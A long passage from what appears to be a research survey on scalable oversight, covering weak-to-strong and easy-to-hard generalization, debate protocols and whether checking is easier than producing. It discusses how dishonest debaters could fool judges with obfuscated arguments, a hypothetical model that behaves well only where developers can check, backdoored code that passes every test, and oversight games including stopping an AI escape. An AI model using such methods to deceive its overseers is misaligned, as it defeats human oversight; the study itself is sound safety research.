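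Another supervisor could solve only 4.3% of problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Training a stronger student on its filtered labels raised the student's AIME score from 18.9% to 26.6%, close to the 27.4% achieved with correct answers. Unfiltered labels already gave 26.0%. However, the training problems came from another collection, and 69% of the solutions that passed the filter were correct, so the supervisor was much better on the training data than its AIME score suggests.

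The filter needs correct labels from a related source, and it worked much worse when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also uses the supervisor's activations, which nobody can read in a person. A version for human supervisors would have to rely on something like their stated confidence, and in these experiments a model's confidence was usually a worse guide than its activations.

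Easy-to-hard generalization takes the idea further. People label only the easy examples, which they can get right, and the student has to extend what it learns to the hard ones. Hase and colleagues tested this on science exams, mathematics problems and trivia, and tried seven ways of deciding which questions were hard:

- the school grade or level of education at which students meet the question
- an expert's rating
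- the cognitive skill it calls for, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument
- the length of the question
- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- how poorly models predict the right answer after various amounts of training, a measure based on model loss

These measures mostly disagreed about which questions were hard. On grade-school science questions, the model-based measure correlated at most 0.14 with any of the human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Expert ratings and grade level were almost unrelated, partly because exam writers include easy and difficult questions for every grade. By every measure, though, models scored lower on the hard questions.

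Despite the disagreement, the main result was similar for every measure. Training on easy questions improved performance on hard questions 70% to 100% as much as training on hard questions did. Ten easy examples in a prompt were often enough, which suggests that they drew out knowledge the model already had. Easy questions can even be the better choice when hard ones are mislabelled more often. In one test where the hard data had twice the error rate, easy data gave better results once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. For college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the improvement and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

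Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less favourable conclusion by measuring how difficult the questions were for language models. They ignored human opinion and estimated difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. Their formula, which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and puts the chance of a correct answer at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−β)). A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance.

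They divided each benchmark into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Models improved mostly on neighbouring levels. Those trained on the easiest questions often gained nothing on the hardest ones, and sometimes did worse than with no training. The difficulty ratings had little connection to human measures such as grade level.

The two studies also trained their models differently and compared them with different baselines, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. The human measures of difficulty are the relevant ones for a human supervisor, because people can label what is easy for people. Kordi and colleagues note that a set of questions that are easy for people will contain some that are hard for models, which may be why training on such a set carries over so well. If so, the good result depends on different things being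 hard for people and for models, and it is weak evidence about tasks that exceed the supervisor's ability and resemble nothing in the training data.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ansh questions whether the tasks people can't judge are the harder ones. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as difficult as AI safety research, but people have worked on it for much longer and have become better at telling good work from bad. Developers could train a model on cryptography, with reliable supervision, and hope that what it learns carries over to safety research. The model would have to generalise to a new subject of similar difficulty. Ansh expects this to be easier than generalising from easy problems to hard ones, but far from guaranteed. A model secretly working against its developers could also recognise which subjects they can check and behave well only in those.

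### Difficulty as a difference in skill

If difficulty depends on the supervisor, one could try to express it as the distance between the supervisor and the system it supervises. Engels and colleagues do this with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A player's chance of winning depends only on the difference in ratings. It is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% for a player 400 points behind.

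Each language model in the study has a general rating, based on public votes on chatbot answers, and two ratings for each game, one as the overseer and one as the opponent. The general rating affects the game ratings only within a certain range. Below that range a model is too weak to play at all, and above it extra intelligence doesn't help, as in noughts and crosses. The table gives the estimates by game for a chain of overseers facing a final opponent 400 points above the first overseer.

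| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

At this distance, the judge in Debate is barely doing better than chance. Debate still seems to do far better than the other three games because a judge who tosses a coin would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others.

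How the ratings change with general ability is more encouraging for debate. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage, as expected when two equally skilled debaters face each other. In the backdoor game, the attackers' rating rose faster than the overseers' because smarter models were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked. Their attacks were no harder to notice.

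A 400-point gap thus has different consequences in different games, and no single number measures how hard a system is to oversee. The study used simple games, with models instructed to misbehave, so its percentages are poor forecasts of real oversight.

### Debate and recursive reward modeling without expertise

The theorem behind debate guarantees that a dispute ends at a calculation the judge can do, but there is no such guarantee when the judge lacks expertise.

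Suppose a layperson has to decide whether acetic acid or chloroacetic acid is stronger. Alice says chloroacetic acid and points to a published table in which a lower number means a stronger acid. The layperson looks up both numbers and settles the dispute. Now suppose one of the compounds is new and appears in no table. Alice says a certain group of atoms draws electrons away and makes the compound more acidic. Bob says another effect outweighs this. They can break the argument into smaller steps, but every step may be about electrons, and the layperson may have no way to judge any of them. The debaters would then be competing to sound more convincing, and honesty might not help.

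Debate can therefore work despite a gap in expertise if the disputed point can always be turned into something the judge can look up, calculate or learn during the debate. This additional assumption concerns the judge as much as the subject. Engels and colleagues' finding that better judges do better in their debates is consistent with this, because it means a strong opponent doesn't make up for everything the judge lacks. Experiments in which non-experts get help from AI test the assumption more directly, though it can be hard to tell from them whether the non-experts lacked facts or skill.

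Recursive reward modeling runs into trouble at the first step, because the user has to judge the first assistant's work without help, and a layperson can't tell whether an assistant has explained a reaction correctly. The user could start with simpler jobs they can check against a textbook, such as looking up published values. Each later assistant would then have to help the user understand the next piece of chemistry. A good chemistry course does roughly this, so the idea isn't absurd, but courses take years and the people who write them already understand the subject.

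If experts exist, a developer can hire them to train the first few assistants. The chain then starts from a much higher level, and the user's lack of expertise is mostly a matter of cost. For knowledge that no human has, the chain must build up from what the best experts can judge, and the argument holds only as far as an assistant can put new findings in a form those experts can check.

Weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require the supervisor to understand why an answer is right. The student model must be capable of answering correctly, the labels must carry some signal, and the supervisor's mistakes must be harder to learn than the truth. The method should handle a wide expertise gap best when people's errors are unsystematic and the model was trained on the relevant literature. The chess experiments and the third-grade examples suggest that recovery can still fall as the gap widens.

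Ansh argues that researchers should treat the two strategies as one field and combine them freely. In one suggested hybrid, a rater comparing two answers can first ask a model to criticise both. The developers then train only on the comparisons the rater felt confident about, or add a confidence loss like the one in Burns and colleagues' experiments. The criticism reduces the number of wrong labels, and the student's own knowledge is supposed to correct some of the rest.

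A critic's effect on the student depends partly on which wrong labels remain. A good critic will point out careless slips, which a student would probably have ignored anyway. If the critic shares the rater's misconceptions, or persuades the rater of its own, the remaining errors will be fewer but more consistent. By Li and Cai's reasoning, such labels could be more accurate and still produce a worse student. Researchers could test this by training one student on assisted labels and another on unaided labels for the same questions, then comparing the mistakes each inherits.

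## Can an honest debater find the flaw with limited computing power?

Irving and colleagues' theorem requires Bob to pick the false half of Alice's claim in every round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later result, that a judge needs to read only a few dozen bits, also relies on Bob to point to the faulty step. Bob can always do this if he has unlimited computing power. Real debaters are AI models with limited computing power, so Alice may be able to build a false argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

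### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. The team found several ways for debaters to cheat and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant, so the new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater, or a teammate, who had not seen the later rounds. The team found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a false argument that both debaters know is flawed but in which neither can find the flaw with feasible effort.

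Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 2048-bit challenge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range and factor the number after about a thousand rounds. Since he can't, he has to guess. One wrong guess can move the debate to a range that contains no factor, where everything Alice says is true and the judge rules for her.

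Bob's own argument is open to the same reply. He can present the quick test with a proof that it works, and Alice can answer that some step of the proof must be wrong, though she can't say which. Every step of Bob's proof that the judge checks will be correct, but so will almost every step of Alice's. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because Bob could explain why factoring is so much harder than checking his proof. But they say they could build an obfuscated argument with no such giveaway for every physics question they studied. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. One already had around 30 statements when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a statement to side with the honest debater.

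They also give a general way to defend a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. She can split each claim again using another such statement. A false claim splits into one true claim and one false one, and a true claim splits into two true ones, so after 20 levels only one of the 1,048,576 claims is false. A debater who guesses at every level has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it.

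The recipe works in formal logic, but in a debate about physics, a debater using it must also find statements that sound relevant. The evidence that people can do this comes from a small group of skilled debaters, and Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could spot the flaws. Barnes wrote in 2025 that the recipe might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. The experiments therefore show that obfuscation is possible in ordinary argument, but not how common it would be between AI systems.

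Even so, it is enough to defeat the 2018 argument, since the honest side's winning strategy may take more computation than any real debater has. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly with the help of random numbers. MA is thought to be far smaller than PSPACE and close to NP, which one agent could reach without an opponent.

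They allow two exceptions. A judge can still trust an argument small enough for the debaters to search completely, or one that it would take many flaws to overturn. Later protocols build on both ideas.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the repeated splitting with cross-examination. Alice writes out her complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes.

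If the full argument takes T steps, some of which need human judgement, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of computation, while the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. When human judgements are predictable, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy* on every question, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other debater does. Alice can't obfuscate, because a person must be able to judge every step and, under the model's assumptions, both debaters can predict what people would say.

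The 2023 paper also covers judgements on which people disagree. In its example, a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that if every estimate is off by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K², but it can be large even when K is small. Taken literally, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step when K is 1, whereas a few dozen raters would usually be enough to tell 75% from 50%. Brown-Cohen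 and colleagues chose those constants to make the proof work, and their computer-checked version uses different ones.

The more serious limit is that Alice has to be able to write the argument down. She can do this in the payment audit because the log already exists. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post from 2024, points out that an AI system may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow. If it solves a problem in 10,000 of its own steps, and each would take 10,000 steps to justify to a person, the full argument would have 100 million steps.

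Alice could do less work by writing her own 10,000 steps, letting Bob pick one, and then expanding only that one, for 20,000 steps in total. But splitting the argument this way also makes obfuscation possible again, because Bob now has to know which of her original steps is wrong, and she can choose steps that neither of them can judge.

The same post discusses letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor. He knows the answer, so he can expose her if she bluffs. This works only if Bob can produce questions that look like the disputed one and whose answers he knows. The post's counterexample is proof-of-work puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, where it is hard even to generate a puzzle together with its solution.

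Barnes and Christiano had already noted that if debaters can write out their entire arguments, developers could train a model to imitate a human checker and use it to check every step. The 2023 protocol has firmer guarantees, because an opponent has a reason to look for the worst step and a person gives the final verdict. But it covers the same tasks, which are those with a complete argument that people could check and an AI would have enough computing power to write.

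### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In 2025, some of the same researchers proposed a protocol that brings back splitting without requiring Bob to locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current account. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of answers is. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim, and a human judges the last one. In each round, Alice earns points if Bob's new estimates differ from his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.

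Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob had to choose one, he would have a 1% chance of finding the false one. Instead, he can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is only one percentage point too low. She knows no more than he does, so she has no reliable way to earn points.

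A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. If all 100 sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can again say that exactly one is false. This denies the conclusion completely, but his probability for any sub-claim Alice picks is off by only one percentage point. To prevent this, her argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims can't cause a large error about the conclusion.

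More exactly, a split is ρ-stable, for some number ρ (rho), if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε. For a conclusion that needs all 100 sub-claims, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. The available points grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so that an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

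The theorem shows that if Alice can answer every sub-claim and knows a stable way to split her claim, then over d levels she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, some Bob can limit her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit doesn't require stability. If no stable argument for a true answer exists, the protocol tends to reject the answer, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't reward a lie.

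Bob needs more computation than Alice. The proof's estimate of the extra computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is 32,768 for five sub-claims and more than a billion for ten, so each split has to be small. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the correct answers, which developers don't have, so they would have to hope that training finds him.

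The guarantee also relies on a weaker equilibrium than doubly-efficient debate does. This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy and the other (Bob) responds to it. In training, that would mean updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The result holds on average over many questions, and its conditions are demanding. If ρ is 4, there are three levels, and the developer wants Alice to be right on more than 95% of questions, the theorem requires her argument to be stable on all but one question in 25,600. She must also be able to answer all of its sub-claims just as often.

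The main theorem in the 2025 version had an error caused by that version's definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gave an informal account of the original version. Barnes praised the mathematics in the comments, but wrote that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. Her original examples remain unsolved, since the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. The 2020 problem was to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and a judge who rejects both has not solved it. Irving agreed. He also explained that Bob has to know what Alice knows, for example because both are copies of one model,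 and that the result doesn't hold if Alice is much stronger than Bob.

### Counting the errors it takes to overturn a claim

The 2026 paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same stable problems with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, turns these answers into a verdict on the claim. Bob can win at once by showing that the verdict is too sensitive to errors in her answers. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues there. When the debate reaches the bottom level, a person judges the sub-claim there.

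In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that two thirds of them, or 66, are sound and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which 17, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a paper she is wrong about. The sensitivity is the inverse of that chance, or about 4.

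Now suppose she says that only 50 of the 99 pass. The sensitivity is 50, because an error about any one of those 50 papers would overturn the majority. A random check may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be certain.

| Papers that Alice says pass | Errors needed to overturn the verdict | Minimum chance that one check finds an error | Sensitivity |
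|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 50.5% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 38.8% | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 25.8% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 10.9% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 50 |
| 99, if the rule requires all 99 | 1 | 1.0% | 99 |

The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*, the smallest total weight the sub-claims can have if no weight is negative and every set of errors large enough to overturn the verdict has a total weight of at least 1. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. The corrected version of the prover-estimator debate paper proves that this measure equals the ρ in its stability condition.

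Bob also uses the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's verdict is wrong, her errors have a total weight of at least 1 out of at most ρ, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, he is still following an error with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

Suppose the soundness of each paper depends on 99 smaller claims, each of those depends on 99 more, and Alice claims a two-thirds majority every time. The bottom level then has 99³, or 970,299, claims. With the rounded sensitivity of 4, a single run of the debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. After 191 independent runs, the chance of catching it is at least 95%. Each run ends with one human judgement, so people judge at most 191 bottom-level claims instead of 970,299.

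Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement here, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 claims and Bob would have to examine them. The 2026 protocol avoids that work but requires more human effort, which is worthwhile when the full argument is too long for any AI system to write.

Its guarantee is also stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. Honesty is again a dominant strategy for both debaters, and the result holds for every question instead of on average. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't have to know which of Alice's answers are wrong or predict her behaviour. An honest Alice still has to answer every sub-claim correctly and find a way to split her claim that keeps sensitivity low at every level.

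If she can't, she loses even when she is right. With a limit of 4, Bob can defeat her claim about 50 of the 99 papers without examining any of them. Developers could raise the limit to 50, but the three-level debate would then need about 374,000 runs for the same 95% chance of catching a lie. Adding levels also increases the number of runs needed. With a sensitivity of 4, a ten-level debate needs on the order of 4¹⁰ runs, or about a million, before Bob can expect to catch a lie once.

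### What any protocol has to pay

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees every sub-claim and can ask for human judgements about the bottom-level ones. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, someone can always plant errors that reverse the final verdict and that the checker will probably miss. With m questions, the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of finding one.

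To be right 95% of the time whether or not there are errors, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions, which is 58 in the three-level example. The protocol's 191 runs are therefore within a factor of about three of the minimum. The 58 questions include those that Bob answers by predicting what a person would say, so the result doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks for one human judgement but Bob has to examine everything.

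The proof assumes that the bottom-level questions are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them. More importantly, it treats human judgement as a *black box*. The debaters and the judge can ask what a person would say about a question, but they don't know enough about how people reach their answers to infer one answer from another.

The factoring example shows how much this assumption matters. Someone who could only ask whether each range contains a factor would have to search them all. The quick test avoids that search by doing arithmetic on the whole number. Doing the same for human judgement would require the ability to "read the code" behind it, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers implausible. The paper leaves open whether more modest knowledge about human judgement could help.

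In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) reach a similar condition without an opponent. They want a single untrusted AI to prove its answer, because they doubt that two debaters would be equally capable or that one of them would be truthful. Earlier work had shown that this can't be done efficiently for every calculation that consults a black box, because if the result depends on all of the black box's answers being right, the checker has to check them all. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in two cases.

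In the first case, the result stays the same when a small share of the answers is wrong, so the checker can spot-check them. If that share is ε, the checker needs at least on the order of 1/ε checks. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, the majority holds despite 16 errors, or about 16% of the answers, so 1/ε is about six. The second case assumes that the black box's answers fit a polynomial of low degree, a fairly simple algebraic formula. The checker then needs to ask the black box only one question. Mathematicians can convert a database into this form, but nobody has shown how to do the same for a person's judgement. So for human judgement, stability is still necessary even without an opponent.

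### A sixth kind of difficulty

The claims about 66 papers and about 50 papers are equally hard in every everyday sense. They concern the same 99 papers, so they require the same reading time and expertise, and a computer can count either majority instantly. But over three levels, the first claim needs on the order of 64 runs and the second on the order of 125,000. In current theory, debate is limited by how sensitive the best available way of splitting the problem is to a single error. This sensitivity is different from computational difficulty, the verification gap, horizon length, the expertise gap and fuzziness.

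Sensitivity matters only when Bob can't find the flaw himself. The claim that a month's log contains no unapproved payment has a sensitivity of 43,200 if each page is a sub-claim, since one bad page makes it false. Debate still handles it easily because Bob can read every page. When the claim is a count of the primes below an 896-bit number, each halving of the range has a sensitivity of only 2, because both halves have to be right, but there are 896 halvings. If Bob can't count the primes himself and has to choose at random, his chance of reaching the error may be as low as 1 in 2⁸⁹⁶.

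Claims about safety often resemble the audit in form. "This program contains no backdoor" is false if one line out of a million is malicious, and Bob may not find that line by reading if it is well hidden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that in prover-estimator debate Alice could support a claim about code with many overlapping tests, so that a mistake in one wouldn't matter much. That is a sensible defence against ordinary bugs, but it would do less against a backdoor that opens only for one secret password, because every test could pass even though the claim is false.

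Obfuscation is also a risk for methods that don't use debate. Barnes and Christiano warned that it might limit iterated amplification, which also depends on splitting questions into smaller ones. Recursive reward modeling faces the same risk whenever an assistant divides an evaluation into questions that no assistant can answer reliably. Each answer may look fine even though the overall verdict is wrong, and the user can't tell which answer to distrust.

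Weak-to-strong generalization doesn't split tasks, so this kind of sensitivity doesn't affect it. It may also suit knowledge that debate handles badly. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justifiably confident because they have seen many similar cases, even though they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A model's knowledge may be similar. They suggest that developers may then have to find a way to trust what the model has learned from data.

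### Testing whether real tasks have stable arguments

None of these theorems shows how many real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in 2025 that enough independent pieces of evidence make an argument stable, but someone still has to establish their independence. The 2026 version of their paper raises the hope that problems fall into two groups. Mathematical claims depend on every step, but a computer can check the proofs. Empirical claims rest on many uncertain observations, so they can still hold despite a few mistakes. Many practical tasks combine the two, as when an engineer uses noisy measurements in a calculation where one wrong sign would ruin the result.

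Barnes thinks that debaters usually having a short, stable argument for whatever they know is an idea with easily found counterexamples, though the counterexamples may be rare. One, which she credits to Christiano, is a model that has learned to translate between two languages without seeing any translated text. It may translate a sentence correctly because of patterns across millions of others, and so have no small set of reasons that it could give in a debate. But she also suspects that the people in her own experiments could have built more stable arguments by using independent lines of evidence.

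Jacob Pfau proposed a way to investigate this in the same discussion. Debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses some other theorem. The judge can't see the proof. Showing that a valid proof could use the other theorem doesn't settle the question, since the textbook may prove the result another way. The debaters have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, which is closer to the judgement used in choosing a research project than to checking a calculation. Developers would know the right answers, so they could measure how often the honest side finds a stable argument.

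A more direct test would measure sensitivity. Researchers could take questions with known answers from medicine, engineering and software, and ask a model to keep splitting each correct answer into sub-claims until a person could judge them. They could then calculate the sensitivity of each split and multiply these values along each branch. Debate would be practical on those tasks if the products were usually below a few hundred. If they usually ran into the millions, the protocol would reject most correct answers or need too much computing power to run.

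Even with low sensitivity, the model would have to answer the sub-claims correctly, including those it never has to defend in a particular debate. Irving points out that mathematicians can rewrite a problem so that it always has plenty of independent evidence, but only by introducing sub-claims that the debaters may be unable to answer. People would also have to agree that the rule for combining the answers, such as going with the majority of papers, is right, which is harder on fuzzy tasks.

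The test should include false answers, with a model trying as hard as it can to defend them. Even if its arguments look as stable as the honest ones, random checks should expose them at the rate the theorem predicts. A lower rate would mean one of the assumptions had failed, for instance because the human judgements at the bottom of the debate were wrong.

Existing experiments can't settle the question. Irving wrote in 2025 that the studies since 2020 had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes recommends using trained judges who engage closely with each debate, and wants researchers to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, instead of whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Debate could raise a judge's accuracy from 60% to 75%, a statistically significant improvement, and still fail on every question where the dishonest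 debater had found an obfuscated argument.

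## Is checking easier than producing, and for whom?

Debate ends with a person checking one small claim, and recursive reward modeling requires a check at every level. Both proposals therefore need at least some checks to take less effort than the work they replace. Leike holds that evaluation is generally easier than generation, but John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees.

### A program that stops

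In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth gives a counterexample from the theory of computation. In a few seconds, a beginner can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can check, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks people believe checking is generally easier than producing because they have NP problems in mind, whose solutions are easy to check by definition.

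Several commenters replied that this compares two different jobs, because the producer can choose a simple program, while the checker has to cope with any program. One of them described a pile of sand that must be more than six inches tall. Making a 12-inch pile is easy, but certifying that a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough takes precise instruments and an agreed meaning of "tall". A customer who receives the second pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that stops can refuse any program that doesn't obviously stop, or demand a proof and refuse any that is too hard to follow.

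Another commenter's example was the product of two primes. For a number like RSA-896, the difficulty of checking depends heavily on what the producer hands over. Anyone with a computer can find two 135-digit primes and multiply them almost instantly. If the checker sees only the product, the best known way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors is to factor it, which takes a long time. If the producer also hands over the factors, the checker only has to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime.

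A supervisor who accepts only work that is easy to check will reject some good work, such as Leike's program that relied on a prime whose primality was unproved. This is tolerable if someone can supply an acceptable alternative.

### Work designed to pass the check

Wentworth answers that sending work back doesn't help against an adversary. If training rewards whatever the checker approves, it favours work that looks obviously fine, even when it's flawed. He argues that secure software is easier to write than to verify, and that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. He thinks almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a mistake carried the death penalty.

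The commenter with the sand pile replied that nobody would dare to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught". If an undetected cheat gains one point of reward and checkers catch one cheat in five, a penalty of more than four points makes cheating a loss on average, since the expected gain at four points is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Occasional detection can therefore discourage cheating, but only the kinds that checkers sometimes recognise. Catching one cheat in five is also not enough if a single undetected cheat would do irreversible harm.

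The same commenter noted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender must search everywhere, but a second AI can do the searching. A person then only has to confirm the flaw it reports. The commenter challenged Wentworth to find software with a vulnerability that people struggle to recognise even when someone shows it to them. Entries to the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, apparently don't qualify, because laypeople can recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone points it out.

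Wentworth was not persuaded, because people would usually fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He cited juries, which hear lawyers attack each other's arguments and still reach unreliable verdicts. Juries are weak evidence, though, because they may misunderstand or ignore the law rather than fail to follow the arguments, as another commenter noted. It is harder to answer the objection that the user still has to decide whether to trust the AI when it reports nothing. That objection also applies to Leike's code reviewer.

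### Air conditioners, fridges and 100 workers

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano about AI to this question. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find faults that make his life worse and would be worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for them, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects alignment research delegated to AI to have hidden faults for the same reason, though he thinks there is a significant chance that delegation would succeed.

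One reply was that researching popular products more often reveals clever features the buyer hadn't noticed. Another was that anyone with unlimited time could find something to improve in any product, so the claim must specify how much research the buyer does. Wentworth agrees that his view is testable but says the tests would be expensive. Until someone runs them, the household goods examples mainly illustrate how his view could be right.

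The comments add cases in which checking is hard for other reasons. A shopper may not know which fridge best serves their own long-term values. An employer may be unable to tell which of 100 workers made the mistake that caused a product to fail. A reader may be unable to tell from a paper alone whether a biological result is correct. One comment presents these as problems outside NP, but another points out that choosing a fridge isn't a mathematical problem at all. The shopper lacks a clear criterion, while the employer and the reader lack evidence, so a cleverer checker wouldn't necessarily help any of them.

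### Picking, verifying and generating

"Checking" can also mean either picking or verifying, which differ in difficulty. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish these two abilities from generating. Picking, which they call discrimination, means choosing the right answer from a list known to contain exactly one. Verifying means judging whether a given answer is right. Generating means producing a right answer from the question alone.

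Anyone who can verify an answer can also pick a right one from a set of options by testing each. Someone who is good at picking may still be unable to verify a single answer, because there is no guarantee that it is right. If a question has only one right answer, anyone who can generate it can also verify a proposed answer by comparing the two. Someone who can verify answers may need a long search to generate one. A four-digit lock, for instance, has 10,000 combinations to test, and every extra digit makes the search ten times longer.

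Producing an answer can be easier than checking one when many answers are right. If 2,500 of the 10,000 combinations opened the lock, random guessing would take four tries on average. Chandak and colleagues use the example of producing two networks that differ by more than their labels. It's easy to produce two with different numbers of links, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for checking every possible pair. Wentworth's example works the same way, because there are endless programs that obviously stop. Having many right answers doesn't always make checking hard, though. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and you can tell whether a number is odd from its last digit.

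The same team compared the three abilities in Qwen language models, using difficult mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question. The models were much better at picking than at verifying or generating, which they did about equally well. Even the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, generated the right answer only about 60% of the time.

That near-tie may be partly due to the scoring. A model got credit for verifying only if it judged every option for a question correctly. If it were right about each of ten options 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get credit for only about 60% of the questions (0.95¹⁰). It could therefore be much better at verifying a single answer than the result suggests.

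Picking has the opposite problem, because the options can give the answer away. A small model trained to choose without seeing the question got 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets about 10%. Human raters in RLHF often pick the better of two outputs, both of which may be wrong, so their skill at comparing outputs is weak evidence that they can verify either one.

### Measuring the gap in language models

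In an early attempt at measurement, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared how well OpenAI models could summarise a text, judge whether a summary had flaws and describe a flaw in words. They put these abilities on a common scale by measuring average summary quality under three conditions. In the first, the model wrote a single summary. In the second, it wrote two and kept the one it judged less likely to be flawed. In the third, they chose between two summaries by how serious a person rated the model's criticisms of each.

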